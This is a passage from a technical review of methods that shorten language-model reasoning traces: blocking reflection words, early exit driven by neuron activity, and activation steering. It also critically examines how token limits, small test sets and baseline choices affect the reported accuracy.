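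In the same model's responses, wrong answers contained twice as many reflection words as correct answers. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two distilled models on AIME, where accuracy fell as the number of reflection words rose. These correlations do not show that the words cause errors, because harder problems lead to both more re-checking and more mistakes.

Ding and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that blocked eight words and phrases, including "wait", "but", "maybe" and "okay". Average accuracy on six mathematics test sets went from 43.9% to 44.0%, with 30.6% fewer tokens. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response probably made blocking look better than it would have with a higher limit. Responses to AIME 2024 without blocking averaged 7,410 tokens, so many must have reached the limit before giving an answer, and some of those might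 have ended correctly with more space.

### Whether the re-check disappears with the word

A model can check its work without using words that signal a check. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (May 2026) tested whether models do this. They suppressed a broad list of words, from "Wait" and "Hmm" to "I", "we" and "Consider", in the distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

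Prompt suppression adds an instruction to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words. Token suppression masks logits and can also block a word that spans several tokens. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the software blocks the third after the model has written the first two. NoWait's search would miss such a word, because no single token contains all of it.

The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt, averaged over five runs.

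| Test set | 1.5B: normal | 1.5B: prompt | 1.5B: token | 7B: normal | 7B: prompt | 7B: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

Token suppression raised the scores of both models on the two general test sets. In mathematics, both forms of suppression lowered accuracy on GSM8K, but on AIME 2024 they lowered it for the small model and raised it slightly for the larger one. Yu and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends more on exact intermediate results and backtracking, so suppression may remove useful checks along with redundant ones.

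The limit of 4,096 tokens makes these comparisons harder to interpret. The small model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so many of its responses must have ended without a usable answer. Suppression may have raised some scores only by helping the model finish within the limit.

Yu and colleagues also gave each model up to 16 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. With token suppression, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 58.8% of AIME 2024, compared with 48.1% normally. They take such gains as evidence that the model can still reach correct solutions without the suppressed words. This inference is reasonable for AIME, where the answers are hard to guess, but weaker for multiple-choice questions, since 16 random guesses among ten options would include the right one 81% of the time.

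One control suppressed random words such as "near" and "large", and the other suppressed words about as frequent as the reflection words. Suppressing reflection words gave higher single-attempt accuracy than either control in every comparison, so it evidently does less damage than suppressing other vocabulary. But the controls also produced some of the gains. On BBH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% normally, 64.9% with the frequency-matched words blocked and 66.0% with the reflection words blocked. The small model's accuracy rose from 28.0% to 32.4% when the prompt listed random words, and to 33.1% with reflection words. The request for formal language may explain most of the small model's gain.

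Yu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, classify the responses to see whether the models still checked their work. Many responses still contained reflection under token suppression, especially those of the larger model. On GSM8K, almost none of that model's reflective responses became non-reflective. In one response to a word problem about apples, the model wrote that it must have misunderstood, reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350 without using any blocked words.

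Prompt suppression had nearly the opposite effect. On GSM8K it eliminated reflection from most of the larger model's responses that had contained it, but on MMLU-Pro it sometimes made "wait" more frequent. A change in the number of reflection words is therefore a poor measure of how much checking changed.

The apple example shows that checking without the words occurs, but the judge's percentages are less certain because they depend on how it classifies sentences. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model judges with human labels on 60 sentences from two stages of a model's training. In the human labels, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other's showed a rise.

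Kou and colleagues also give evidence that a model can become good at mathematics without the word. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning that started from base models in which "wait" was practically absent. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 cases the word remained practically absent. By contrast, when similar base models were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 of the 14 resulting models acquired the habit of writing it. The word is thus largely a habit of phrasing picked up from training data. But blocking it may still hurt a model that has learned to begin its checks with it, which may be why distilled models lost more accuracy on hard problems under NoWait.

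In a model that does use "wait", the word can also indicate an error in the preceding reasoning. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, a version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 wrote it in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. Blocking the word would prevent its needless use after correct reasoning, but the model would then have to detect real errors in some other way.

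## Reading and steering internal activations

NoWait acts on the logits, while other methods act on the activations that lead to them. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, which has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, and the final vector determines the logits. The activation at a layer is the vector at that point. Because it reflects the earlier text as well as the current token, it may show whether the model is about to finish or re-check its work. Software can read activations to decide when to stop the reasoning, or change them to make the reasoning shorter.

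### Neurons that signal the end of thinking

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT*, looked for individual neurons that become active as a trace ends. A neuron is a small unit within a layer, and its activation is a single number that sets how strongly it contributes to the token's vector. NEAT selects the neurons once for each model:

1. The model solves 20 problems from the MATH training set, and the software stores the traces.
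2. At the end of each trace, the software measures how much each neuron raises the log-probability of the end-of-thinking token, and keeps the top 300.
3. It then keeps only neurons that make the top 300 in at least 60% of the traces and are active mainly late in the trace.

For the last test, the software computes the average position of a neuron's activity, where $c_t$ is its activation at step $t$ of $T$:

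$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\frac{c_t}{\sum_{s}|c_s|}$$

A neuron that is equally active throughout scores about 0.5, and one that is active only in the last tenth scores about 0.95. NEAT requires an average of at least 0.6.

NEAT averages the activations of these neurons at the ends of the 20 traces to form a reference pattern. During generation, it computes the cosine similarity between this pattern and the current activations, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the similarity is above 0.6, NEAT ends the trace. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, NEAT only masks the logits of five reflection words. It takes either action only if the neurons are at least a fifth as active overall as in the reference pattern.

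In one example, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model has to find the angle between two lines. Similarity reaches 0.48 when the model finds that the lines are perpendicular, so NEAT blocks reflection words. The model still double-checks its calculation once, and NEAT ends the trace when similarity reaches 0.68. The response is 1,358 tokens long instead of 2,198.

The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, with the change in tokens. Liu and colleagues also ran DEER and CGRS, which both rely on trial answers.

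| Model | Full reasoning | NEAT | CGRS | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.6 | 55.0 (−23%) | 48.7 (−43%) | 52.6 (−22%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.2 | 71.7 (−22%) | 71.3 (−29%) | 69.6 (−20%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0 | 66.1 (−23%) | 64.7 (−15%) | 61.8 (−15%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6 | 74.0 (−24%) | 72.5 (−38%) | 68.0 (−43%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 75.6 (−23%) | 75.8 (−30%) | 68.2 (−42%) |
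| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 80.5 (−28%) | 80.8 (−25%) | 74.3 (−39%) |

NEAT kept accuracy within 0.6 points of full reasoning on five of the six models. On the smallest, it lost 2.6 points on average and 5.5 on AIME. CGRS did about as well on three models, but NEAT needs no trial answers. In timed runs of Qwen3 models on AIME 2024, NEAT reduced the time per question by 21–23%, while CGRS increased it by 41–63% despite writing fewer tokens.

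Much of NEAT's saving comes from blocking words. On MATH-500, blocking alone cut the 7-billion-parameter model's token use by 18% and early exit alone cut it by 14%, compared with 22% for both together. With early exit alone, lowering the exit threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 87.2%.

Liu and colleagues argue that selected neurons are a better signal than the whole activation vector. When they instead compared the last layer's whole vector with a reference, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 80.6%. But reasoning also stopped much earlier, after an average of 1,301 tokens rather than 2,914, so the test does not show which signal is better at the same length.

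Like shortcut decoding, NEAT needs access to the model's activations. Liu and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that adding the monitoring to highly optimized serving software may take extra engineering work.

*Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) presents ASAG, a method that uses the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the model switches from one kind of reasoning step to another, ASAG checks the model's confidence and the entropy of its attention, which is high when attention is spread over many tokens. It then ends the trace, lets it continue, adjusts the logits to strengthen the reasoning, or tries to get the model out of an unproductive line of thought. On Qwen3-8B, the paper reports a 3.2% rise in average accuracy with nearly 40% fewer tokens.

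### Building a steering vector

Steering changes the activations instead of monitoring them. In July 2025, Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, introduced activation-steered compression, or ASC. They collected two solutions to each of 50 questions, a long one by the model itself and a short one by GPT-4o, which they told to use mathematical notation and as little English as possible. They ran each question and solution through the reasoning model, recorded the activation $h$ at the last token in one layer, and averaged the differences:

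$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h(q_i \circ s_i) - h(q_i \circ l_i)\bigr)$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $s_i$ its short solution, $l_i$ its long solution, and $N$ is 50. Averaging tends to cancel what is specific to each question and leave what separates short solutions from long ones. During generation, the software adds a scaled copy of the vector to the same layer at every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

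For example, if activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) for the short solutions and (1, 2) for the long ones, the difference $v$ would be (2, −1). A scale $\gamma$ of 0.3 would then add (0.6, −0.3) to every activation.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.8 → 89.0 (−61%) | 88.6 → 88.6 (−50%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.2 → 89.2 (−34%) | 89.1 → 89.3 (−67%) |
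| QwQ-32B | 93.8 → 94.2 (−51%) | 96.5 → 96.4 (−46%) |

The savings are large and accuracy barely changes, but neither test set is as hard as AIME. Azizi and colleagues also drew the 50 questions from the datasets they tested on. Because a different model, GPT-4o, wrote the short solutions, the vector may partly capture GPT-4o's style.

### Steering away from particular behaviors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *SEAL* to reduce re-checks (reflection) and changes of approach (transition) rather than wordiness in general. They ran each model on 1,000 MATH training problems and split the traces at blank lines. They labelled a piece as reflection or transition if it began with "Wait" or "Alternatively" or contained a phrase such as "another approach", and as execution otherwise. The steering vector is the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two types. SEAL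 adds it only at paragraph breaks, where the model is about to start a new step.

The "11% improvement in accuracy" in SEAL's abstract comes from testing the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, always picking the most probable token. With the more usual random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, the model's accuracy without SEAL rose from 67.0% to 79.9%, and SEAL's gain shrank from 11.0 points to 1.7. The table gives the results with sampling.

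| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.9 → 81.6 (−26%) | 29.6 → 32.2 (−15%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.7 → 91.3 (−19%) | 49.7 → 56.3 (−11%) |
| QwQ-32B | 91.1 → 92.5 (−13%) | 76.2 → 82.8 (−12%) |

Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the logits of reflection words. The models then re-checked their work more often using different wording, whereas steering with SEAL reduced these reworded checks too. Even so, the two methods gave similar results on MATH-500, where QwQ-32B scored 92.1% with 3,150 tokens when the logits were lowered and 92.5% with 3,160 tokens with SEAL.

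Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built separate steering vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. GPT-4o labeled these behaviors in reasoning traces from 500 tasks. Each vector was the average activation where the behavior occurred minus the average over all the traces. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its behavior more common, and subtracting it made the behavior rarer. They cut every response at 1,000 tokens and didn't measure accuracy or reductions in length, so their results don't show whether steering these behaviors makes reasoning more efficient.

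### When the scale is too large

If $\gamma$ is too small, steering has little effect. When Azizi and colleagues increased $\gamma$ for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the traces at first became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell sharply.

They choose $\gamma$ by limiting how much steering may change the next-token probabilities. The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, which must not exceed $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If $a$ is the size of the change in the logits per unit of $\gamma$, and this change is nearly linear, the largest permitted scale is

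$$\gamma_{\max} \approx \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

A vector that moves the logits twice as much therefore gets half the scale. The chosen value was close to the point where accuracy began to fall. But the limit applies to each token separately, and $a$ is a median over 50 sample activations, so small changes can still add up over thousands of tokens.

Too much steering can even make the output longer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, contrasted questions on which all five of a model's responses exceeded 16,000 tokens with questions on which all five stayed under 1,000. The difference between the average activations gave a direction $r$, which they scaled to length 1. They then reduced the part of each activation that lies along $r$:

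$$h' = h - \alpha\, r\,(r^{\top} h)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that part completely, and values above 1 reverse it. As $\alpha$ increased for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the token count fell, levelled off and then rose again beyond 1.5, almost to its starting value. When asked what power of 4 equals 8, the model wrote a 1 followed by endless zeros.

Huang and colleagues blame noise in $r$, meaning parts of it unrelated to overthinking. They found that ten directions accounted for over 70% of the variation in the activations, so they kept only the part of $r$ within a small set of main directions. They call this correction manifold steering and report that it cut tokens by up to 71% on mathematics while maintaining or improving accuracy. They also report shorter output on programming and science questions.

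The way they collected the activations may have added to the noise. They took the activation at the end of the response for the long examples but at the end of the question for the short ones, so the direction may partly capture the difference between a finished response and an unanswered question.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, also found that strong steering led to repetitive output, whether they used a large scale or steered many layers at once. No setting was best for all four of their models, so they recommend a small trial on each new one. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns of a problem that can occur even without repetition. A vector that always pushes the same way has no stopping point, so it can push a model past concise reasoning into too little reasoning.

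### VERS and a comparison on the same questions

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a steering vector by editing text. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. Vitenko trained such a pair for Qwen3-1.7B and built the vector in four steps:

1. In one correct trace, find the 35 paragraph breaks just before the model starts to doubt its work.
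2. Have the first model describe the activation at each break, including what text is likely to come next.
3. Replace the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution continues.
4. Have the second model reconstruct an activation from the original and from the edited description, and average the differences.

VERS adds the resulting vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. On GSM8K, it saved 45.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, it saved 31.3% and lost 3.1 points, and on 128 competition problems, it saved 14.1% and lost 7.0 points. Asking the model to solve problems concisely was a strong alternative. It saved 34.9% of the tokens on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, and on MATH-500 it saved 23.9% and lost 1.8 points.

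Vitenko also compared several methods on Qwen3-1.7B, using 400 other MATH problems with four samples per problem and counting DEER's trial answers. Accuracy with normal generation was 91.4%.

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| SEAL, default | 16.4% | −1.1 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.8 |
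| Reflection words blocked everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
| Reflection words blocked at the start of paragraphs | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.9 |

SEAL improved accuracy in its original paper but not here. Half-strength VERS shortened reasoning much more than SEAL for a similar loss of accuracy, and DEER shortened it the most. Each change in accuracy is uncertain by about ±1.5 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

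Another experiment compared steering with stopping, starting from the same partial reasoning. On 387 questions, mostly from GSM8K, Vitenko let the model think until four trial answers in a row agreed. Compared with letting the model continue normally, returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, and closing the trace so that the model could write a full answer lowered it by 3.9 points. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining thinking by 75%, from 2,388 tokens to 588, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, though the true change could be anywhere from −3.2 to +2.7 points.

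The losses on hard problems suggest that VERS also suppresses useful checks. In 1,000 normal traces, only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. Vitenko tried building the vector only from episodes that left a right answer unchanged, but it was almost identical to one built from episodes that corrected a wrong answer (cosine similarity 0.98–0.99). A small classifier could partly predict upcoming useful checks, but turning off the steering at those points preserved no more accuracy than turning it off at random, and saved fewer tokens.

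### Using a vector on another task or model

Within one model, a steering vector built from one dataset works fairly well on another. Azizi and colleagues built one vector from MATH-500 and another from GSM8K, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Swapping them lowered the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.2 points on each test set and made its traces 6–14% longer. SEAL's programming results also come from a vector built on mathematics. With that vector, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7% on LiveCodeBench, slightly better than the 49.0% it scored with a vector built from programming traces. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the mathematics problems were more varied.

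A vector does not transfer directly to another model. The other model's activations may have a different number of entries, and even if the number is the same, corresponding entries need not represent the same thing. The best layer also differs. Venhoff and colleagues steered backtracking at layer 12 in a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters and at layer 29 in a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion.

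To move the VERS vector to larger Qwen3 models, Vitenko ran the same text through the source and target models, recorded about 46,700 pairs of activations, and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. The vector's strength also needed tuning for each model.

| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, competitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
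| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random vectors sent through the same maps made the output longer, so the savings depend on the direction of the vector. But the larger models already solved at least 97.8% of the MATH problems without steering, so that set is a weak test of whether steering reduces accuracy. All the models came from one family and shared a tokenizer, and all the tasks were mathematics.

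The right steering strength is hard to guess. At a strength of 2, the largest model reached the token limit in 39% of its attempts at competition problems. Vitenko chose a strength of 1 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at that setting.

### How far "training-free" applies

All these methods need examples. NEAT needs 20 traces, ASC needs 50 pairs of solutions and a second model to write half of them, and SEAL uses 1,000 traces. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) controls the length of reasoning with a vector derived from the long and short versions of a single example.

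Some methods also rely on trained components. VERS needs only one trace to build its vector, but Vitenko trained the autoencoder on about 900,000 activations and did not test whether handwritten descriptions would have worked as well. A vector built without the autoencoder, by subtracting the average activation before "Wait" from the average before ordinary paragraphs, saved 20.1% on MATH-500 and lost 1.5 points. FlowSteer, introduced in *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, replaces the fixed vector with a learned transformation that depends on the input, so it is not strictly training-free.

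## Accuracy on easy and hard problems

Most methods save a smaller share of the tokens on hard problems than on easy ones, and many also lose more correct answers on the hard ones. For example, the steering method VERS saved a smaller share of tokens and lost more correct answers on competition problems than on grade-school ones. Some studies, however, report no extra loss of correct answers on hard problems. Much of the disagreement seems to come from low token limits and small test sets.

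Savings shrink on hard problems partly because the model takes longer to reach its first answer, which leaves less of the trace to remove. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the first candidate answer appears much earlier on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME, and that models re-check their answers more on MATH-500. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* reports that reflection words become more frequent as problems get harder, which seems to contradict the finding on re-checking. Both can be true if models use many of these words while still looking for a first answer. "Wait" would then often start a needless re-check on an easy problem and a needed change of approach on a hard one.

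*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2026)* divided the AIME 2025 problems into easy and difficult by each model's usual accuracy and applied an early-exit rule called CUSUM. On the easy problems, the rule saved many tokens with minimal loss of accuracy on every model. On the difficult problems, it shortened the output of the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 20.2% but saved less on Qwen3 models. *TERMINATOR* reports that the point where overthinking begins is clear on easy problems and hard to find on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

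On questions the model can't solve, there may be no good stopping point. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025), which introduced EAT, shows gains on GPQA Diamond only for questions the model solves at least 80% of the time. On the full set, EAT was no more efficient than a fixed token limit.

### NoWait on distilled models

Wang and colleagues tested whether blocking reflection words does more harm on harder problems. They compared Qwen3-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with smaller distilled models. The table gives accuracy without and with NoWait.

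| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 69.2 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | 59.6 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | 57.1 → 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | 53.5 → 76.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | 49.1 → 40.9 |

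The three distilled Qwen3 models lost about 5 points on AIME 2024 and 13 to 17 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B gained 2 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2 on AIME 2025. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 8 points on AIME 2024 while writing only 7% fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they learned from, so they cannot check their work properly without the reflection words.

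*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with a steering vector that suppresses re-checks. The distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.1 points of accuracy on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH-500. QwQ-32B, whose training also included reinforcement learning, lost 0.1 and 0.3. The losses differed partly because the same steering strength shortened QwQ-32B's traces less, but a gap remained when both models' traces on MATH-500 were shortened by similar amounts.

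In both studies, however, the models trained by reinforcement learning are also the largest. Yan and colleagues compared distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones coped better with less reflection. When Liu, Shen and colleagues blocked improbable uses of "Wait", three models with 32 billion parameters lost similar amounts, although only one of them was distilled. Size may therefore explain much of what looks like an effect of training. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B had no advantage at all, since it lost 6 points while the 14B and 8B models lost about 5. (Qwen3-4B's 23-point gain there would put it far above the 32B model, and is probably an error.)

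The AIME 2025 baselines are also odd. Without blocking, Qwen3-32B scores lower than the three smaller models in its family, but with blocking, scores rise with model size. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) sampled 100 traces per problem from Qwen3-8B and measured 73.2% on AIME 2024 and 64.5% on AIME 2025. Against those baselines, NoWait's scores would be losses of 0.5 and 4.5 points instead of 4.7 and 14.6. This suggests that high baselines account for part of the reported losses, although it is only a rough comparison because the two experiments may have used different prompts and token limits.

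### The thinking-token penalty by difficulty

Ding and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in June 2025. They sorted their MATH-500 results for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by official difficulty level, from 1 to 5. Blocking reflection words left accuracy close to normal at every level and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens.

This model is distilled, so the kind of training does not explain why it did better than the distilled models under NoWait. Three other differences might:

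- NoWait blocks more words, including some very common ones, so it interferes more with ordinary sentences.
- Level 5 of MATH-500 is easier than most of AIME, where NoWait's largest losses occurred.
- Ding and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens, compared with 32,768 for NoWait.

The paper's AIME results are less reassuring than its MATH-500 results. With blocking, accuracy fell from 21.8% to 20.1% on the 2024 problems and from 20.4% to 18.8% on the 2025 problems, a loss of about 8% of the correct answers in each case. Gains on AMC and OlympiadBench partly offset these losses in the average. The reported averages, 43.9% without blocking and 44.0% with it, don't match the six individual scores, which average 41.5% and 40.9%. By that calculation, blocking lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points.

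### How a token limit creates apparent gains

The 8,192-token limit affects measured accuracy because researchers usually mark unfinished responses wrong. Any method that shortens responses therefore gains points by letting more of them finish, even if it makes the reasoning worse.

Suppose a model attempts 100 hard problems. It finishes 60, 48 of them correctly, and reaches the length limit on the other 40, 20 of which it would have answered correctly with a higher limit. Its score is 48%. A shortening method makes 6 of the 48 correct answers wrong but lets 30 more responses finish, 12 of them correctly, so the score rises to 54%. If the limit were high enough for every response to finish, normal reasoning would score 68%. The shortened version would score at most 64%, if it got all 10 remaining problems right.

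*Settle*, which trains the model to stop earlier, shows this effect in real data. On MATH-500 with a limit of 16,384 tokens, training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 93.9% to 94.4% when unfinished responses counted as wrong, but lowered it from 95.2% to 94.7% on the same responses when the software made every unfinished one give an answer.

In Ding and colleagues' study, blocking the words reduced failures from excessive reflection and truncation from 86% to 37%. If these are shares of all wrong answers on MATH-500, such failures fell from about 89 to 41, while other errors rose from about 15 to 70. Either many responses that were previously cut off now finished with a wrong answer, or blocking caused new mistakes elsewhere. In both cases, accuracy stayed level because other errors replaced these failures. Yu and colleagues used an even lower limit of 4,096 tokens, so their results raise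 the same doubt.

In DEER's first results, from April 2025, the method may also have recovered answers that a better test setup would not have lost. On MATH-500, Yang and colleagues found that DEER raised the accuracy of the distilled 14-billion-parameter model from 86.0% to 87.0%, but Yan and colleagues measured 91.4% for the same model without any shortening. Both studies allowed 16,384 tokens, so the limit alone can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues always picked the most probable next token, which can trap a model in a loop until it reaches the limit, while Yan and colleagues averaged ten sampled runs. On AIME 2024, DEER raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 26.7% to 33.3%, but Wang and colleagues measured 34.7% for that model with normal reasoning, using five runs and twice the token limit.

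Newer models need higher token limits. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B had not finished 67% of its AIME responses after 16,384 tokens, or 33% after 32,768. At a limit of about 4,000 tokens, forcing an answer raised its score by 56 points on GPQA Diamond but only 9 on AIME. The model had often reasoned enough to answer the GPQA questions by then, though lucky guesses contribute to that gain, while it usually needed more reasoning on AIME. Forcing answers removes the penalty for not finishing, but researchers also need a high limit to measure what full reasoning could achieve.

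### Sampling noise on 30 problems

Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a method does worse on difficult problems. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score in a single run is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{30}} \approx 0.089$$

for a model that solves 60% of one year's AIME. An error of 9 points is almost three problems. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 12.6 points, so a gain or loss of two or three problems in one run is weak evidence. *SAT* (2026), for instance, lists a 3.3-point gain for DEER on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, the equivalent of a single problem. On MATH-500, DEER lost 2.4 points, or 12 problems. At an accuracy of 95%, the standard error on 500 problems is only about 1 point, so the loss on MATH-500 is better evidence than the gain on AIME.

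The formula overstates the standard error when two methods are tested on the same problems, because it treats all the problems as equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always solves 15 of the 30 problems, never solves 6, and solves each of the other 9 a third of the time. It still averages 60%, but only the last 9 problems vary between runs, so the standard error falls to 4.7 points. Averaging five runs reduces it to 2.1 points, and the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 3 points.

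By this rough standard, each of the 5-point losses with NoWait on AIME 2024 could be due to chance, although every distilled model losing points by chance is less likely. The losses of 13 to 17 points on AIME 2025 are too large to be sampling noise, so they must reflect either a real drop in accuracy or differences in how the baseline was run.

Repeated runs on the same 30 problems measure a method's accuracy on those problems more precisely, but researchers may still know little about its accuracy on competition problems in general. Zavidnyi and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 60 AIME problems, and the 95% confidence intervals for Qwen3.5-4B were still ±8.5 to ±10.8 points at limits of 16,000 tokens or more. Those intervals account for the possibility that another set of 60 problems would have been easier or harder.

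### Results split by the model's own success rate

Average accuracy can hide losses on hard problems because most test sets contain many problems that are easy for the model. Yan and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 questions by how often the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each one in ten attempts, then steered the model away from re-checking.

| Normal success rate | Questions | Accuracy, normal → steered | Tokens saved |
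|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 399 | 98.0 → 94.8 | 33.2% |
| 50–80% | 41 | 60.0 → 53.2 | 26.3% |
| Below 50% | 60 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 20.0% |

In this experiment, accuracy barely fell on the 60 hardest questions and fell most on the 41 in the middle group. Yan and colleagues suggest that reflection rarely helps on the hardest questions. The model also had few correct answers to lose there. About four-fifths of the lost answers came from the easy group because it was so large. The hardest group is small enough that a 10-point loss there would lower the overall score by only 1.2 points.

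The table probably exaggerates the loss on easy questions and understates it on hard ones. Yan and colleagues appear to have used the same ten normal attempts both to sort the questions and to calculate the baseline. A question that the model solves 75% of the time has a 24% chance of being solved at least nine times out of ten, which would put it in the easy group with an inflated baseline. In a second set of attempts, its score would tend to fall even without steering, while scores on hard questions would tend to rise. Sorting by one set of attempts and calculating the baseline from another would remove this bias.

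### Abandoning an approach too soon

A model can also fail by changing its approach too often. Wang, Liu and colleagues described this in January 2025, in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, and called it underthinking. On hard problems, models similar to o1 often dropped a promising line of thought before it led anywhere. Their remedy, the thought-switching penalty, lowers the logits of words such as "alternatively" for a limited time after each new line of thought begins:

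$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v - \alpha & \text{if } v \in S \text{ and } t < t_0 + \beta \\ z_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the set of switching words, $t_0$ is the position where the current thought began, $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty and $\beta$ is its duration in tokens. With $\alpha = 3$, a switching word with a probability of 50% falls to about 5%. The model can still switch thoughts if the word is probable enough, and can switch freely once the penalty ends.

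This penalty was meant to improve accuracy on hard problems by making the model persist with an approach. Later methods block many of the same words, but to save tokens. Ding and colleagues describe their method as an aggressive version of an earlier logit penalty because it prevents the words from appearing at all. Blocking the words permanently stops the model from abandoning a good approach, but it also makes it harder for the model to switch when its approach is bad.

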